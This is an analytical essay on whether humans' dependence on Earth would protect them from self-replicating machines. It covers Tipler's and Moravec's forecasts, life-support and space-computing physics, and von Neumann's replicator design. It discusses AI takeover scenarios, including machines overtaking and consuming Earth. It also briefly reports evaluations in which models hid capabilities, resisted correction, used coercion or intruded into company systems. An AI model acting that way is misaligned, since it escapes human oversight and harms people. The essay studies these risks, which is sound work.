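# Does human dependence on Earth's environment give humans a lasting advantage over self-replicating machines?

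## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that people have little to fear from advanced machines because the machines would move to space and leave Earth alone. On this view, humans need Earth, but machines do well in space, where most energy and raw material are. Parts of this argument go back at least to the 1970s, mostly in essays and interviews.

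A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a set of machines, that makes working copies of itself, which can also make copies. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) summarizes its core. The machine carries a description of itself and uses it twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as text to copy into it. The machine does not have to start from nothing, and Hintze points out that no known organism does either. A virus, for example, gets its whole metabolism and copying machinery from its host. Engineers therefore ask about closure, the share of a replicator's own parts, energy and information that it can supply from its surroundings.

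Synthetic life, the wider term, covers anything made by design that maintains and reproduces itself, whether it is metal and silicon or living chemistry. Whether such a thing is alive depends on the definition of life, and Hintze lists five families of definitions. He tests the Darwinian one, which requires reproduction, inherited variation and differences in reproductive success. Some replicators don't meet it. For example, an AI model that copies the file holding its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) makes an exact copy, and such copies can spread but cannot evolve.

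A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what humans want. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, misalignment makes a loss of human control more likely. Musheno writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that studies have not shown that any deployed frontier model has a lasting goal incompatible with human control, though models in staged tests have hidden their capabilities, resisted correction and used coercion. Lo and Zhao (2026) report in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

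The argument about space addresses a worry about machines that both multiply on their own and have goals that people do not share. A machine can have one of these traits without the other, since a self-replicating factory could be perfectly obedient and a misaligned chatbot has no body to reproduce.

### Why anyone treats machines as competitors

Bardi's *The Limits to AIs* opens with a classic demonstration of competitive exclusion, the principle that two species cannot stably share one niche. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with one food supply, and one species went extinct. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied the idea to machines in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). He wrote that intelligent machines threaten us, "however benevolent", because they are "alternative inhabitants of our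 ecological niche". They would take fewer resources to produce and maintain than people, so the same resources would support more of them.

Hintze is more careful and says he cannot answer whether AI and humans compete for the same niche. The argument about space amounts to saying that machines, unlike *Paramecium* in a flask, have somewhere else to go.

There is also a case against the whole comparison. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the urge to dominate is typical of creatures that had to grab resources before their rivals did, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness, which tends to produce flattery rather than conquest. That seems right about today's chatbots but may not stay right. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) starts from the fact that AI systems play a growing part in designing their successors, so success at propagating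 descendants will start to shape what later systems are like. Humans decide which lineages get computing power, "at least initially", but machines multiplying in the asteroid belt might have no users to select them for usefulness.

### Tipler's essay and Moravec's forecast

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, put the optimistic argument in its shortest form. The website Edge had asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Humans, answered Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, fit only "a thin spherical shell of oxygen around a small planet", while AIs will have the entire universe to expand into. They will leave Earth and never look back, so neither side has a reason for violence. He compares their departure with humanity's own from the East African Rift Valley, which almost everyone left and to which, he suggests, nobody wants to return.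 (The comparison is less tidy than he makes it. People spread from there over the rest of the planet, and people live there still.)

Tipler's second argument concerns the character of AIs. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker for the claim that violence falls as technological civilisation advances, and he credits the fall to the free exchange of ideas that science depends on. He reasons that AIs will start out as individuals with no tribe and will need a non-violent scientific attitude to adapt to the extremes of space. This argument is weak, because Pinker's evidence concerns humans and Tipler gives no reason why surviving in a vacuum should require non-violence. The argument from resources doesn't depend on it, since it would apply even to hostile machines, provided that somewhere other than Earth suited them better.

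Others have reached similar conclusions. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, quoted in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, expects AIs to notice that most resources lie outside our "thin film of biosphere". Bardi imagines a boundary between humans and machines, like a treeline.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) imagines humans on Earth in permanent retirement, living off taxes on companies that robots run. The arrangement depends on politics, since only humans vote, and they write both the tax code and the laws built into each company's software. Moravec counts the vote among "the very few advantages humans retain". His scheme does not rely on human bodies being suited to Earth.

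His companies move into space partly because Earth heavily taxes large and dangerous facilities, and partly because they can handle big structures and energies more cheaply there. He notes that a sunlit vacuum suits electronics and optics but kills organic life. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could use local material to grow into a facility of almost any size. People who want to turn themselves into machines must also leave Earth. They give up their vote and their right to live there, and receive a severance payment large enough for a homestead in space.

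When a parent company fails, its division in space no longer answers to customers or voters. The division rarely meets a situation that triggers its built-in laws, and those laws fade anyway as it redesigns itself. Moravec calls these orphaned divisions, together with the former humans, "Exes". They specialise and trade, and they tend to eat neighbours that fall behind. He expects most of them to behave decently, because a reputation for decency is useful among beings that live forever. He also suggests that Earth's companies may need laws that commit them to a planetary defence.

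By 1995 Moravec was blunter. In a *Wired* interview that year, excerpted in Elon University's database of predictions, he called an orphaned research division "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In a second excerpt there, he said the machines in space would develop at their own pace, overtake those on Earth and eventually be tempted to use the planet for their own purposes. He did not think humanity would last long after that. Platt reports in *Superhumanism* that when the interviewer objected that the system of laws and policing for robot companies looked unstable, Moravec replied, "It is unstable." This does not seem to have upset him, since he regarded the machines as our descendants and expected them to re-create us in simulation.

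Notes from a workshop discussion of Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) describe another version, in which the machines obtain all of Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and in exchange give human minds a synthetic world to live in. Some of the audience doubted that practically immortal beings would keep a competitive drive.

Moravec's dates deserve little trust (in 1978 he expected "truly smart machines by 2010"), but the sequence of events does not depend on them. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, read him as predicting "temporary stability", in which the AIs in space would leave Earth alone for some time. Tipler starts from much the same position as Moravec but concludes that the peace would be permanent.

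### Two claims that sound like one

People often treat two claims as one. The home-advantage claim is that humans would win a competition with machines on Earth because humans are adapted to it and machines are not. The separation claim is that the two would not compete, because machines would settle in space and leave Earth to humans.

The claim that humans have an advantage on Earth and the claim that machines would leave it can each be true without the other. Suppose that machines on Earth corrode, overheat and run short of chips, while people get by on farms and rain. Humans then have the advantage, and they may well need it, because these problems don't by themselves make the machines leave. Or suppose that machines outdo people everywhere, including on Earth, but do so much better among the asteroids that building factories on Earth isn't worth the trouble. Humans would then survive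 even though they couldn't defend the planet against the machines.

Economists have a distinction that fits. The home-advantage claim needs humans to have an absolute advantage on Earth, meaning that they simply do better there than machines. The separation claim needs only a comparative one: machines may lead in both places, so long as their lead in space is larger. (A worker who can be in only one place goes where the lead is larger. Whether a machine that can copy itself has to choose is another matter.)

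Moravec's 1978 essay describes this second situation. He wrote that machines only as clever as people would have "enormous advantages" in competition, and even greater ones away from the places where people usually live. Tipler doesn't claim that humans would win a fight on Earth either. In his argument, humans stay because they need Earth's shell of oxygen, and they are safe only because the machines leave. The two writers this argument relies on most therefore give almost no support to the claim of a home advantage, and anyone who wants to defend it has to argue from biology and engineering instead.

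For the argument to work, humans must depend on Earth, that dependence must help them in a contest with machines, and the help must last. If machines cannot yet make their own chips, people have an advantage, but only until machines can make them.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the separation claim looks like this:

1. Machines can live off Earth. They can run, repair themselves and multiply there. Moravec's early evidence was the price of exploration: the Apollo project put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, while Viking landed machines on Mars for one billion.
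2. Most resources are there. The sunlight, metals, ices and other matter beyond Earth far exceed what the planet offers.
3. Machines will go there. Resource pull, the incentive to put activity where energy and materials are most plentiful or cheapest, outweighs the cost and trouble of leaving.
4. Having gone, they will not want Earth, whether for its surface, its matter or the sunlight that falls on it.
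5. This will stay so, even as the machines multiply and use up what lies closest to them.

The conclusion needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being true. These figures are only illustrative, and a false premise would not by itself mean disaster for humans, because machines might stay friendly or humans might keep control of them for other reasons. The home-advantage claim is not one of the five premises, but a fallback that starts to matter if premise 3, 4 or 5 is false.

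The five premises also don't cover the years before machines leave Earth, when they are built in human factories and run on human power grids. They assume, too, that humans stay on Earth. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) puts machines "far ahead of us" at working in the Solar System, but describes it as a distinct possibility that people will follow in their own habitats, in which case humans and machines would meet again in space.

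Premise 1 undermines another reason for optimism, a problem Tipler does not mention. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they would need us. Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model of this idea with two interacting populations, humans and AI systems. In it, AI systems that share the same technology can all fail together, and humans can restore them. As long as the systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population weakens the AI population too, which stops AI from driving human numbers to zero. Once the systems can recover unaided, humans can die out. The model only shows what follows from its assumptions, but machines that can live and multiply among the asteroids can restore themselves, so the truer premise 1 is, the less we can rely on machines needing us.

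Human dependence on Earth can also be read as a weakness. Tipler opens by saying that Earth is doomed because the Sun will one day engulf it, and that no carbon-based animal is adapted to living anywhere else. He thinks humans are safe from the machines, but the only way he offers them to escape Earth's destruction is to copy their minds into computers and join the AIs. The Sun's expansion is billions of years away, so it hardly matters in practice. Moravec's 1978 list includes nearer dangers, such as a deadly virus and a major asteroid strike, and he concluded that a humanity that gave up progress would almost certainly go extinct in the long run. A conflict would make the weakness worse, because machines spread through the Solar System could lose every outpost on Earth and carry on, whereas humans could not survive the loss of Earth.

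Different evidence bears on each premise. The first depends on what humans and machines each need from their surroundings, how far research on self-replicating machines has come, and whether AI systems could keep running and multiply without people. The same facts decide the home-advantage claim. The first and second premises both depend on how machine industry could start and grow off Earth, since asteroid ore is useless to machines that cannot refine it. Whether AI computing is already moving into space provides some present evidence on the third. The third and fourth both depend on whether AI systems would leave Earth or use Earth and space together. Synthetic organisms and microscopic machines test the fourth differently, because a replicator made of living chemistry may need exactly what the biosphere contains. The fourth and fifth depend on whether Earth would stay habitable during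 a machine expansion. That question also raises a danger neither premise covers, which is that machines with no interest in the planet could still ruin it. The fifth premise determines how long any human advantage would last.

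## What do humans and machines each need from their surroundings?

Earth suits people, but the home-advantage claim also requires Earth to be a bad place for machines. That is less obvious, because air and water damage machines in some ways and help them in others. "Machines" here mostly means AI chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. An AI system needs this hardware, which is more delicate than a drill or a furnace, wherever it runs.

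### Air, oxygen and heat

People's most immediate need is pressure. According to NASA's *Habitable Atmosphere* (2023), the water in a body at 37°C begins to turn to vapour at 6.27 kilopascals, about 6% of the pressure at sea level. Chips and other solid electronics work even in a vacuum, although they have no air there to cool them.

Whether people get enough oxygen also depends on its pressure in the lungs, not its percentage of the air. NASA (2022) calculates this pressure as (P − 47) × F, where P is the surrounding pressure in millimetres of mercury, F is the fraction of the air that is oxygen, and 47 is the pressure of the water vapour that the airways add. (This 47 is the 6.27 kilopascals above in different units. At that surrounding pressure, the lungs would hold water vapour and no oxygen.) At sea level the formula gives (760 − 47) × 0.209, or about 149. NASA's normal range is 145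 to 155, but NASA accepts up to 356 indefinitely and 127 for only a week. Its standard for spacecraft also limits carbon dioxide to an hourly average of 3 millimetres of mercury, about 0.4% of sea-level pressure. Machines need no oxygen, and it mostly harms them, through rust and fire.

People cool themselves by sweating, so the heat they can stand depends on humidity as well as temperature. Wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, combines the two and marks the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. The best-known theoretical limit for people is 35°C. *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) tested this limit by looking for the point at which volunteers' bodies could no longer keep up with the heat. Penn State, which ran the experiments, puts that point at 30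 to 31°C in warm, humid air and at 25 to 28°C in hot, dry air. A later paper, *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (2025), gives a range of 26 to 31°C from such laboratory work. The limit for survival is different from the limit for keeping a steady body temperature, but it is not reliably higher. The model in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (2024) puts the survival limit between 25.8 and 34.1°C for young adults, depending on conditions, and as low as 21.9°C for older ones.

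Chips run far hotter than that. The orbital design in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) holds its electronics at about 80°C, and most processors slow down or switch off only when the silicon gets near 100°C. But a chip produces its own heat in a very small area. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) explains that this heat has to pass through the chip's package, the circuit board and the surrounding structure before a radiator can get rid of it. Hot spots form on the chip, so parts of it can overheat even when its average temperature is safe.

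### Getting rid of heat

On the ground, air and water carry heat away from a machine. In a vacuum it can only radiate. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of a surface radiates as εσT⁴. Here T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and ε, the emissivity, compares the surface with a perfect radiator. For a flat panel at 300 K (27°C) with an emissivity of 0.9, radiating from both faces:

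2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 830 watts per square metre

One megawatt of computing therefore needs about 1,200 square metres of solar panels. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, reports an industry figure of 13,000 square feet, which is the same area. The largest data-centre sites on the ground use up to a gigawatt, which would require more than a square kilometre of panels.

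This calculation leaves out sunlight. A panel facing the Sun, with a coating that absorbs a fifth of the light, takes in about 270 watts per square metre, a third of what it radiates, so radiators work best edge-on to the Sun. Running hotter helps a great deal because the heat radiated rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 350 K, the megawatt needs only about 650 square metres. Real designs fall short of the ideal. The tether design sheds 2 kilowatts from a panel of 2 by 3 metres, or about 330 watts per square metre, so a megawatt would need about 3,000 square metres. That panel weighs only about 5 kilograms, so enough panels for a megawatt would weigh roughly 2.5 tonnes. If the preliminary figures hold, the size of radiators in space is a bigger problem than their weight.

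Cooling in orbit can work, but engineers are still learning how to do it. Google launched a test satellite with four AI chips in 2026, and Scripps News reports that the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down and cool off.

Now take the same megawatt on the ground. If cooling water warms by 10°C on its way through, about 24 litres a second will carry the heat off, and a pipe 12 or 13 centimetres across can deliver that. If the operator lets the water evaporate, 0.4 litres a second is enough, or about 36 tonnes a day. Air works as well, although it takes roughly 80 cubic metres a second for the same 10°C rise. Evaporation at this rate is why data centres strain local water supplies, but a town's water supply is a small part of what Earth has to offer. The atmosphere and the oceans are an enormous heat sink, and nothing in orbit replaces them. (Whether they would still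 serve an industry large enough to warm the planet is a separate question.)

### Power, radiation, gravity and repair

An adult uses roughly 2,400 kilocalories a day, or about 115 watts. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can draw 700 watts. But the person needs more land, because crops typically store 1% or less of the sunlight that falls on them as food, while a solar panel turns about a fifth into electricity. With average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, a person needs at least 60 square metres of field and the chip needs about 18 square metres of panel, not counting the factories that make the chip. Moravec's claim that machines need fewer resources than people is therefore plausible for sunlight, at least if one chip does as much useful work as one person.

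Earth shields both people and machines from radiation. The air above each square metre of ground at sea level weighs about ten tonnes, as much as a slab of aluminium nearly four metres thick. Satellites operate with far less shielding. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) assume the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium, and estimate that chips behind it in low orbit would absorb 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year. They exposed Google's Trillium chips to a proton beam to test how much radiation they could withstand.

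The chips withstood high doses of radiation. In stress tests, their memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rad, or 13 years' worth of exposure, and one chip was still running AI workloads correctly at 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested. A whole-body dose of about 400 rad, received all at once, kills roughly half of people who get no treatment.

Errors are harder to deal with than outright damage because a stray particle can flip a bit and make the chip return a wrong answer with no sign of failure. The Google team saw about one of these silent errors per 17 rad, or nine a year for each chip in orbit. At one answer a second, about one in three million would be wrong. The team considers that tolerable for answering queries but says the effect on training needs more study. The dose also depends heavily on the orbit. At an altitude of 1,600 kilometres, the tether design would receive an estimated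 1,000 rad a year even behind its shield of water and aluminium, so after two years the memory would reach the dose at which problems begin.

Astronauts lose bone and muscle in weightlessness, and nobody has spent much more than three days on the Moon. Nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy in the Moon's gravity, which is a sixth of Earth's. Chips work the same at any gravity, but many factory processes don't, because pouring, boiling and settling depend on weight.

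People's clearest advantage is in repair. A body mends itself using food, water and oxygen, and a couple can produce a new body from the same inputs. In engineers' terms, people on Earth have very high closure. A failed chip must be replaced with one from a factory, and the factories that make AI chips are all on Earth. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list reliability and repair in orbit among the significant remaining challenges. But this advantage comes from the current state of machine industry and has little to do with Earth's air and climate.

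### Is Earth a bad place for machines?

In *AI and Planet Earth are incompatible*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, archeon (2023) argues that Earth is a poor place for AI and expects AI to set up on the Moon instead. Earth, in archeon's view, has too much water, strong gravity, and weather that adds to the cost of building and maintenance.

Earth's surface does have drawbacks for machines. Night, cloud and air all reduce solar power, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a panel in a suitable orbit receives up to eight times as much energy a year as it would at middle latitudes on the ground. Gravity makes everything harder to lift and far harder to launch. Metal also rusts. Under the international standard ISO 9223, bare carbon steel loses 25 to 50 micrometres of thickness in its first year in a moderately corrosive climate, and can lose up to 200 on an exposed coast.

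Steel rusts slowly. Even at a steady 50 micrometres a year, rust would take a century to eat 5 millimetres into a beam, and paint or zinc coating slows it further. Electronics are more vulnerable because their conductors are very thin, so operators keep them indoors in filtered, dry air. Ships and pipelines last for decades in salt water because people scrape, paint and replace them, so for now corrosion is one reason machines need people.

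The Moon is not obviously a better place for machines than Earth. A commenter on the post pointed out that its extreme temperature swings are bad for silicon, and archeon agreed but would still prefer that problem to Earth's. At the lunar equator, the surface goes from about 120°C at noon to about −130°C before dawn. Night lasts two weeks over most of the Moon, so a solar-powered machine there would have to store far more energy than it would on Earth.

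The post also leaves out what Earth provides for machines, which includes concentrated ore as well as cooling and shielding. Copper makes up roughly 0.006% of the planet's crust, yet mines commonly work rock that is about 0.5% copper, because geological processes have already concentrated the metal there. Hot water did much of this by dissolving metals out of large volumes of rock and depositing them in small ones. So although archeon has no use for water, water is a large part of the reason mining on Earth is cheap.

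Earth is a poor place for machines to collect sunlight but a good place for them to do most other things. archeon partly concedes this, writing that AI could overcome all of these problems, but only with effort it could have used for something else. That tradeoff may support the separation claim, but it gives people no advantage over machines that accept it.

### How far can people loosen their dependence?

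If people could live anywhere, their dependence on Earth would protect them less and also be less of a weakness. The International Space Station shows how far engineers have got in supporting life in orbit. In *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS*, Chen, Reuland and colleagues (2025) describe how its life support system turns urine into drinking water, then splits some of that water by electrolysis to make oxygen. These processes are so closely linked that a blocked toilet can disrupt the water, the air and the temperature control. One of the station's three toilets was out of action when they wrote the paper.

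Water recycling has worked well on the space station. NASA says the station has demonstrated 98% recovery, up from 93 or 94% before engineers added a unit that dries out the leftover brine. Each person uses about a gallon a day, so at 98% the loss is around 28 litres per person per year. Another NASA page, *Environmental Control and Life Support Systems (ECLSS)*, gives only about 90%, which would mean a loss of 140 litres. The brine unit is still a technology demonstration, which may explain the difference.

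Oxygen is harder to recycle. The station can recover only half of the oxygen in the carbon dioxide that the crew breathe out, and NASA wants at least 75% (Dominguez, Reidy and colleagues, 2024, *Reliable and Efficient Electrochemical Recovery of O2 from Metabolic CO2*). Recovery is limited by a shortage of hydrogen. The station's Sabatier reactor needs four molecules of hydrogen to turn one of carbon dioxide into water and methane, but splitting water yields only two molecules of hydrogen for each molecule of oxygen. The station then vents the methane, and the hydrogen in it, into space. Solid waste leaves in cargo ships that burn up in the atmosphere, and nearly all the food comes from Earth.

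Experiments on the ground have recycled a larger share of their material by using plants. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 370-day experiment in Beijing in which volunteers lived sealed inside a habitat called Lunar Palace 1. Two crews of four took turns, and the longest single stay was 200 days. They grew 35 kinds of plants on 120 square metres and raised mealworms for protein. Beihang University, which runs the habitat, reports that it recycled 98.2% of its material, up from 97% in a 105-day trial with three people in 2014. The university claims a world record for an experiment of this kind.

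The 98.2% figure makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because water dominates a figure of this sort and a crew used about 74 kilograms of it a day. The habitat recycled all of its water and oxygen, but by dry weight it produced 73% of the food. The remaining food and the electricity came from outside. When the researchers cut the power for a few hours as a test, carbon dioxide rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour. At that rate, starting from 600 parts per million, it would exceed NASA's limit in about half a day.

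Biosphere 2, a sealed glasshouse in Arizona, ran for longer and on a much larger scale. *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* (Dempster, 2008) describes its 1.27 hectares, which held a rainforest, a small ocean, a marsh, a savannah, a desert and a farm, with some 30,000 tonnes of soil. Eight people lived in it from September 1991 to September 1993. Sunlight came in through the glass, and an energy centre outside supplied electricity, heating and cooling, so the building was closed to matter but not to energy. Two expandable chambers, called lungs, let the air swell and shrink without forcing it out through the joints. The building leaked less than 10% of its air a year, as much as would escape through a single hole 19 millimetres wide.

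Over the first 475 days, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.4%. Microbes in the soil, which was unusually rich in organic matter, used up oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but exposed concrete inside the building absorbed much of it first, forming calcium carbonate. By NASA's formula, air with 14.4% oxygen provides an oxygen pressure of about 103 millimetres of mercury even at sea level, far below the 127 that NASA accepts for a week. The project had to bring in oxygen from outside (Kenyon College, *What Went Wrong?*).

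Dempster's main interest is in how easily nobody might have noticed. Let C be the concentration of oxygen inside, Cₐ the concentration outside, r the share of the air that leaks and is replaced each day, and f the daily change that the life inside causes. Then:

dC/dt = (Cₐ − C)r + f

In Biosphere 2, f averaged about −140 parts per million a day. Had 1% of the air leaked each day, oxygen would have settled only about 1.4 percentage points below the level outside, and Dempster's simulations suggest that this would have hidden the decline. Some earlier test chambers leaked more than that, so they could look stable because Earth's air kept topping them up. (Lunar Palace leaked about 0.04% a day, which makes its steady oxygen level more convincing.)

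In all these trials, people could do without Earth's air and water only by relying on more machinery. Off Earth, a person needs what a machine needs, including power, cooling, shielding and spare parts, plus an artificial biosphere. Dempster adds that explorers would want some way of making medicines, and proof over years or decades that pests and slow-building contaminants would stay under control. Nobody has run such a trial for that long.

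### Does being adapted to a place win contests there?

Suppose, then, that people stay on Earth and machines compete with them there. Biologists measure the advantage of being native to a place with reciprocal transplant experiments, in which they raise two populations at both home sites and compare how well each survives and reproduces. Hereford (2009), in *A Quantitative Survey of Local Adaptation and Fitness Trade-Offs*, pooled 74 such studies, mostly of plants. On average, the natives' fitness exceeded the newcomers' by 45% of the average fitness at the site. The natives did at least as well as the newcomers in 71% of comparisons, or 65% leaving out ties. He thinks these figures are probably too high, because researchers tend to run such experiments where they already expect to find adaptation.

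Home advantage is therefore common and fairly large, but natives still do worse than newcomers about a third of the time. The weakness of trade-offs between sites is a bigger problem for the home-advantage claim. Each population did better at home in 48% of the pairs that Hereford could compare, while one population did better at both sites in 43%. Doing well at one site was only weakly associated with doing worse at the other (correlation −0.14). So a newcomer's success elsewhere is weak evidence that it will do badly here.

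In Hereford's data, the trade-off grew stronger as the two environments became more different, and no two sites differed as much as a meadow and an asteroid. Defenders of the claim can fairly cite this for organisms. It may not apply to machines, because an engineer can design one machine for vacuum and another for rain, while a transplanted plant has to use the same genes at both sites.

Yoder (2020), in *New paper*, describes a later analysis of local adaptation studies, which suggests that other species may often exert stronger selection than physical conditions such as high altitude. If the same holds between humans and machines, being adapted to Earth's air and temperature matters less than being adapted to one's rivals, and humans have no evolutionary history of competing with machines.

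Introduced species show what can happen when the rival is new. Red squirrels had lived in Britain for thousands of years when landowners began releasing North American grey squirrels in the 1870s. Greys have since replaced them across most of England and Wales. They get more out of acorns and live at higher densities, and they carry a virus that seldom harms them but kills reds. The reds had lost none of their adaptation to British woodland. (Such cases give a lopsided picture, since people remember the invaders that succeeded. By an old and much-disputed rule of thumb, only about one introduced species in ten establishes itself in the wild, and only about one in ten of those becomes a pest.)

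Beavers are closer to the case of machines, because they rebuild the place they move into. After Argentina released some in Tierra del Fuego in 1946, they dammed the streams and flooded the beech forests along the banks. The trees were well adapted to growing beside a stream, but that did not help them once the valley was flooded. People are an even better example. Human bodies suit warm climates, yet people live in Greenland by making warm surroundings for themselves, and they have driven large animals out of places to which those animals were far better adapted than people were.

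Hereford's figures come from natural field sites that neither population had rebuilt, and from contests between populations of the same or closely related species. In such conditions, adaptation is a decent guide to which population wins. The figures support a modest version of the home-advantage claim, in which people can live off soil and rain while machines still need filtered air and a supply of parts. We can infer little from them about a newcomer that can build its own shelter, bring in its own energy and reshape the land.

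Humans' close adaptation to Earth could even be a disadvantage against self-replicating machines, because humans have more to lose when conditions change. A machine that can't tolerate rain needs a roof, while people who lost breathable air would need a sealed habitat like Biosphere 2, supplied with extra oxygen.

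## How far has research on self-replicating machines come?

Engineers have built robots that can assemble copies of themselves from finished modules they can't make, and 3D printers that can make a large share of their own parts but can't assemble them. Nobody has built a machine that can both make its parts and assemble them, let alone one that starts from rock. The theory is much further ahead, since von Neumann had worked out the logic of replication by 1948.

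### Von Neumann's design

A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a plan to work from. The copy must also have the plan, or it could not reproduce in turn. A complete plan would therefore seem to have to include a plan of itself, which would have to include a plan of that plan, and so on forever.

Von Neumann avoided this by using one plan in two ways. His design has four main parts, which *Dalek* (2026), a paper that adapts the design to software agents, labels with letters:

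- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from parts around it.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, sets A and B to work in the right order.
- The description, G, specifies A, B and C, but does not describe G.

The machine then reproduces in three steps:

1. C starts A, which reads G and builds a new A, B and C.
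2. C starts B, which copies G and puts the copy into the new machine.
3. C detaches the new machine and switches it on.

B can copy G without interpreting it, just as a photocopier copies a page. G therefore doesn't have to describe itself, which avoids an endless series of plans. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a different order with the same result, in which B first makes two copies of the description and A uses up one of them while building.

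It is easy to overlook the copier. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) writes the work of a constructor as

(A, d_X) → X

where d_X is the description of a machine X. Give A its own description and the result is (A, d_A) → A, a second constructor with no description. It is sterile unless someone hands it a description from outside. A complete replicator M, which has a copier as well, gives (M, d_M) → (M, d_M), and its offspring can do the same again.

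Living cells divide the work in the same way. Ribosomes build proteins by following genetic instructions, while other enzymes copy the DNA regardless of what it encodes. Von Neumann described this arrangement five years before biologists knew the structure of DNA. His design also allows evolution. Its fifth part, D, can be any extra machine that the replicator carries but does not need for reproduction. G also describes D, so an error in that description changes the offspring, which can still reproduce and pass the change on.

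### What the proof leaves out

All this shows that replication involves no contradiction, but it doesn't show where the parts come from. Von Neumann's constructor picks up elementary parts from its surroundings. Getting parts is even easier in the version he devised in 1952–53, which is set in a cellular automaton. This is a grid of squares in which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to fixed rules and the states of its neighbours. The constructor makes a part by changing the state of a square, which needs no ore or power, and nothing wears out. Von Neumann remarked in his lectures that treating parts this way left out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half.

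Almost anything can replicate if its surroundings do enough of the copying. The computer scientist Chris Langton later designed small loops that copy themselves in a cellular automaton and are far simpler than von Neumann's machine. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* points out that these loops need not contain a universal constructor.

The Financial Times article *Can we make robots that eat other robots?* (2026) recounts how the psychiatrist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made a replicator from plywood shapes in 1959. When they added a "seed" shape to a sack of the others and shook it, loose pieces clicked together to form more copies of the seed. A year earlier, the chemist Homer Jacobson had described a model railway on which a train waiting in a siding detected the right cars as they passed and switched them off the main track to form another train like itself.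 Both are replicators, strictly speaking, but the Penroses had to cut the shapes and shake the sack themselves, and Jacobson's train could not make railway cars.

### Closure, and the parts that are hard to make

Closure is the share of its own needs that a replicator can supply, and it has three kinds. Closure in matter means making every part, along with supplies such as lubricants and solvents, from material at hand. Closure in energy means collecting enough power for the whole process, including refining the ore and building the equipment that collects the power. Closure in information means carrying all the instructions and handling all control, measurement and fault-finding. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) sets a similar standard for a physical universal constructor. The user may supply only knowledge, so the machine has to provide its own power and raw materials and maintain itself.

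Engineers call the components that a replicator can't make "vitamins", and "imported parts" is the plainer name. Suppose a machine of mass M makes a share c of its own mass. Each copy then needs (1 − c)M of imported parts, so a stock of imports with mass S is enough for

S / ((1 − c)M) copies.

At 70% closure, a tonne of imports supports about 3.3 tonnes of new machines. At 99% it supports 100 tonnes, and at 99.9% it supports 1,000. Growth stops at every level once the imports run out, which gives whoever makes the imported parts some control over the machines' growth. That control weakens as closure rises, because a modest stockpile can last through many generations of machines.

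The parts that machines can't yet make for themselves are mostly bearings, motors and chips. A ball bearing needs very hard steel balls that are round to within a few thousandths of a millimetre or better, while an ordinary 3D printer lays down plastic in lines about 0.4 millimetres wide. A motor combines several materials that don't go through the same machine, such as insulated wire, magnets and an iron core. Chips are the hardest to make, because they start from silicon with less than one part in a billion of most impurities and go through hundreds of processing steps in factories that cost billions of dollars.

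An engineer can always raise closure by adding a machine that makes the missing part, but then the replicator has to copy that machine too. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, ran into this problem when they designed a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms that would copy itself from asteroid material. The smallest printers that extrude plastic filament filled with metal powder weigh less than 20 kilograms, but printers for solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100, so one of them would outweigh the entire probe. They decided to bring microchips and other microelectronics from Earth and estimated that the probe could then copy 70% of its mass. They think such a design would be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen probes.

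A replicator that can make 70% of its own mass is further from full replication than it sounds, because chips weigh almost nothing. It could make 99% of its mass and still depend completely on a factory on another planet for its chips.

### Cornell's cubes and the RepRap printer

The best-known early robot of this kind came from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) described modular robots that reproduce using cubes, later known as molecubes. Each cube is about 10 centimetres across and is cut diagonally so that one half can swivel against the other. Electromagnets on its faces grip neighbouring cubes. A tower of four cubes bends over, picks up loose cubes and stacks them into a second tower, which helps with its own construction.

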